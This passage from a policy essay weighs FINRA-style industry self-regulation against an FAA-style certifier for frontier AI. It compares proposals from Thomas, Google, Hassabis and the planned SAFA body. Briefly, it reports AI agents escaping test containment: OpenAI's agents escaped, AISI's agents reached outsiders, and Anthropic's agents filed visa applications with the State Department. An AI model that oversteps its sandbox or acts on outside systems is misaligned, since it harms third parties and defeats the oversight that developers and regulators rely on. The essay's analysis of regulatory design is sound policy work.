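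FINRA writes most of the detailed rules for brokers, on matters such as record-keeping and the treatment of customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, must approve any major change after public comment, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, as Thomas notes in a follow-up article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

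Congress built this system in stages. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and put the stock exchanges, which already wrote rules for their members, under its supervision. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers who traded outside the exchanges form a similar body, and the National Association of Securities Dealers registered under that act the next year. Brokers could at first stay out and answer directly to the SEC, but Congress ended that choice in 1983. In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

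### FINRA's record

In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The association responsible for policing the dealers also owned the market. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for lax enforcement, and it agreed to spend $100 million on improvements. According to Thomas, the scandal also led the SEC to require board seats for the public.

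Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm was a member of FINRA, and of its predecessor before that, while he ran a huge fraud that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Both organizations inspected the firm regularly but did not find the fraud, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA said it had no authority over Madoff's investment-advice business, where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority and had received detailed warnings, but it missed the fraud too. Industry and government inspectors both failed, as they had at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

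The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. This suggests that FINRA often leaves offenders in the industry, but it cannot show whether a government agency would have done better, because there is no comparable group of brokers outside FINRA's oversight.

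Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with others and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of industry control. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, since it would have to do FINRA's work if FINRA did not exist. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that such bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published the paper.

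### The AI versions of 2026

In his April article, Thomas proposed that Congress create a supervising agency and require all large developers to join an industry body, with the Frontier Model Forum serving as that body. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer released the model without running them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer.

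Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed on July 14 with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas revised his own plan in much more detail at the end of July.

| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Thomas, July |
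|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests? | The industry body, with help from developers' staff | The FARO, working with federal experts | The new body, at first in consultation with developers | The body's technical staff; the government approves the rules |
| Who can block a release? | The industry body; the agency could sue if it failed to act | The FARO checks safety practices before release, but has no stated power to block | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | The body, by withholding a pass; the agency can suspend a released model |
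| Who pays? | Developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Providers of computing power |
| Who sits on the board? | One member per company, plus independent directors | Independent directors and industry representatives | Members include independent technical experts and open-source representatives | An independent majority, plus members whom developers elect |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | No separate rule | Covered if they reach the frontier | Only models on a government register |
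| Foreign models | No separate rule | Covered on the US market; countries could recognize one another's checks | Covered if they reach the frontier | Covered, but foreign firms get no vote |

Anyone can run an open-weight model or remove its safeguards, because its developer publishes the weights. This makes such models hard to regulate through their developers, especially foreign ones. Thomas would therefore put the duty on American companies that offer these models to users, and require them to declare that they have not weakened the safeguards. The government would pay for testing. This could work for businesses, but he admits it would not stop a determined individual from downloading a foreign model.

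Google's plan is the most lenient. Each company would first write its own framework and hire an auditor to check whether it had followed it. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Real standards would come later. Google lists the American Medical Association among the bodies that write and enforce binding rules under government supervision. This is a poor example, because American doctors don't have to join the association and it cannot take away their licenses.

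Under Hassabis's plan, developers would voluntarily submit models for assessment up to 30 days before release. Passing would become compulsory once the assessment had proved reliable. Thirty days is far longer than Irregular typically gets for an assessment. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlights that the regulator could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

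Most of these plans focus on release, so they would do little about a hacking test that a developer runs on its own premises months earlier. Thomas's July version goes furthest, since its inspectors would also examine training and models that a company uses only internally. A regulator that ran its own tests would also add to the hazard. AISI's agents reached outsiders in July, and a new regulator could make the same mistake.

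Much less is known about the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, cite unnamed people who said that the new regulator would report to the SEC and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. AI companies would help set the standards, as would Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks. The plan could still change, and its reported outline left open who would fund the regulator, who would sit on its board, whether it could block a release, and how it would treat open-weight and foreign models.

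### From a White House draft to an industry plan

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

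The three companies responded with a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that would operate without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers were also unsettled.

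SAFA would name FINRA as its model but lack the features that give FINRA its force, because without a law no developer would have to join and no agency could overrule it. Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). SAFA would be closer to INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, but it would lack the backing of a government regulator like the one that can close an INPO member's plant.

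A supervised industry regulator remained possible. On October 4, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force is also considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

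By early December SAFA had apparently not launched, and the government was still relying on the voluntary White House accord. On December 3 officials and the six companies that had signed it agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by December 31, then adopt minimum standards for those controls by January 31. The controls, which are meant to keep models from accessing outside systems "in unexpected ways," address the summer's failures more directly than a review before release would, but the companies will set the minimum standards themselves.

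### The aviation alternative

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner for passenger service until the FAA certifies the design. The manufacturer must prove that the aircraft is safe, and government officials decide whether the proof is good enough.

Aviation law also covers hazardous testing, which the FINRA-style plans largely neglect. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before it flies. Test flights must normally take place over open water or thinly populated areas and cannot carry paying passengers. An equivalent for AI would require a developer to obtain permission and show that its containment works before running a dangerous test.

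But the FAA depends on industry too. It lets approved employees of manufacturers do much of the checking, and it let Boeing do much of the review of the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how the software worked. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This is a problem for both models, because a government agency that lacks its own experts may end up relying on the company it regulates.

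Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages as an industry body, including industry funding and faster procedures. He thinks this is unlikely because good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year and Congress does not pay civil servants that much. He also argues that a private board offers more protection from politics now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also favors independent standards and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls.

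Both points are reasonable, but pay seems easier to fix than the conflict of interest in an industry body. Congress could let a public agency charge fees and pay special salaries. Political control is harder to avoid under either design, because a government agency would supervise the private board.

Clayton has also cited aviation, recalling in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people raised concern that the two duties conflicted.

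Anthropic has not committed to one design. It is helping to plan SAFA, and its draft bill would require officials to persuade a judge before halting a model, whereas the FAA can simply refuse a certificate. At the end of November, Amodei also presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

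### A dozen members instead of 3,000

FINRA can expel a small brokerage firm and few others would notice. An AI regulator would find it very hard to shut down one of its members, because there might be only about a dozen of them, each rich and politically influential, and some of them suppliers to the military.

Funding would also give each member more leverage. If 3,000 firms share the cost of a regulator equally, each pays about 0.03 percent of its budget. If 12 firms do, each pays about 8 percent, and losing any one of them would leave a noticeable gap in the budget. Thomas would avoid this by charging the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are leading providers of computing power and also develop AI, so his levy would reduce their influence less than it appears.

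Thomas replies that a small membership also makes oversight easier, because a fraud like Madoff's is harder to hide among 12 developers than among thousands of brokers. He is probably right that officials could watch 12 companies closely. But OpenAI itself was slow to notice its agents' escape, so the regulator would need access to the companies' records and enough staff to search them.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but use only outside money to fund the work of defining what counts as safe. This protects the most important decision, provided that Congress or another outside funder supplies the money.

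### Rules against newcomers

Established companies may write rules that keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those developers writing them.

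Thomas answers that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of following safety rules would hardly deter anyone. That is a good answer about cost, but a rule can exclude a competitor without being expensive. For example, no open-weight model could comply with a rule that every model keep a filter its developer controls. The definition of a frontier model matters for the same reason. Thomas recognizes this in his July plan and has the government define the term, whereas SAFA would write the criteria itself.

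His July plan gives no vote to companies that deploy open-weight models, although they would have to obey the government's rules for those models. Hassabis would give open-source developers a place on the board, which seems fairer, but a few seats would not protect them if the large companies usually voted together.

### Antitrust and delegated power

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Companies may usually agree on a technical safety standard, but they take a greater legal risk if they jointly delay products or refuse to deal with a company that ignores the standard. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would be especially risky without legal protection, because customers would have fewer new models to choose from. The Nasdaq dealers' conduct shows that collusion is a danger even where a regulator supervises the industry's body.

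Congress could exempt safety rules from antitrust law if a public agency has approved them. Until then, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can shield voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust claims. SAFA, as its founders planned it in September, would have neither protection.

The Constitution also limits how much public power Congress can give a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such a body may help a government agency regulate but may not make the final decisions. Congress had put horse racing under a private authority supervised by the Federal Trade Commission. In 2022 a federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional because the commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

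In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a firm out of business before the government reviews the case. The ruling was preliminary, but an AI body that shut down a developer on its own authority would face the same argument.

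These limits favor a strong supervisor. Thomas would have the agency approve every rule, and write one itself if the industry body missed a deadline for producing an adequate one. That would also discourage the body from writing a few weak rules and stopping. But the more power the agency has, the less the private board can protect the rules from politics, and that protection was one of his main reasons for preferring a private body. He would require public comment, stated reasons and court review for the agency's own rules, which would restrain a hostile administration but not stop it.

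### Enforcing rules without settled tests

An inspector cannot tell whether an AI model is safe as reliably as a FINRA inspector can check a broker's records against its customers' accounts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI.

OpenAI's attempt to find a common yardstick illustrates the difficulty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, the company proposes that developers show adequate safeguards each time their models pass a capability threshold. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

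perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first piece of text, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* pieces. If a model always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A model's perplexity score depends on which text the developer uses and how the model divides it into pieces, so two companies can get different results for equally capable models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. A regulator that relied on perplexity alone could let through a dangerous model if its developer had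 improved its reasoning without improving its predictions. OpenAI would also use other tests, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

Both proposals deal with this uncertainty by starting cautiously. Hassabis would update the tests about every three months and make them compulsory only once they had proved robust, while Google would begin with audits of procedure. This caution is sensible, because an unreliable test is a poor basis for banning a model. But neither plan sets a date for moving to stricter requirements, and the companies would help decide when the tests were good enough.
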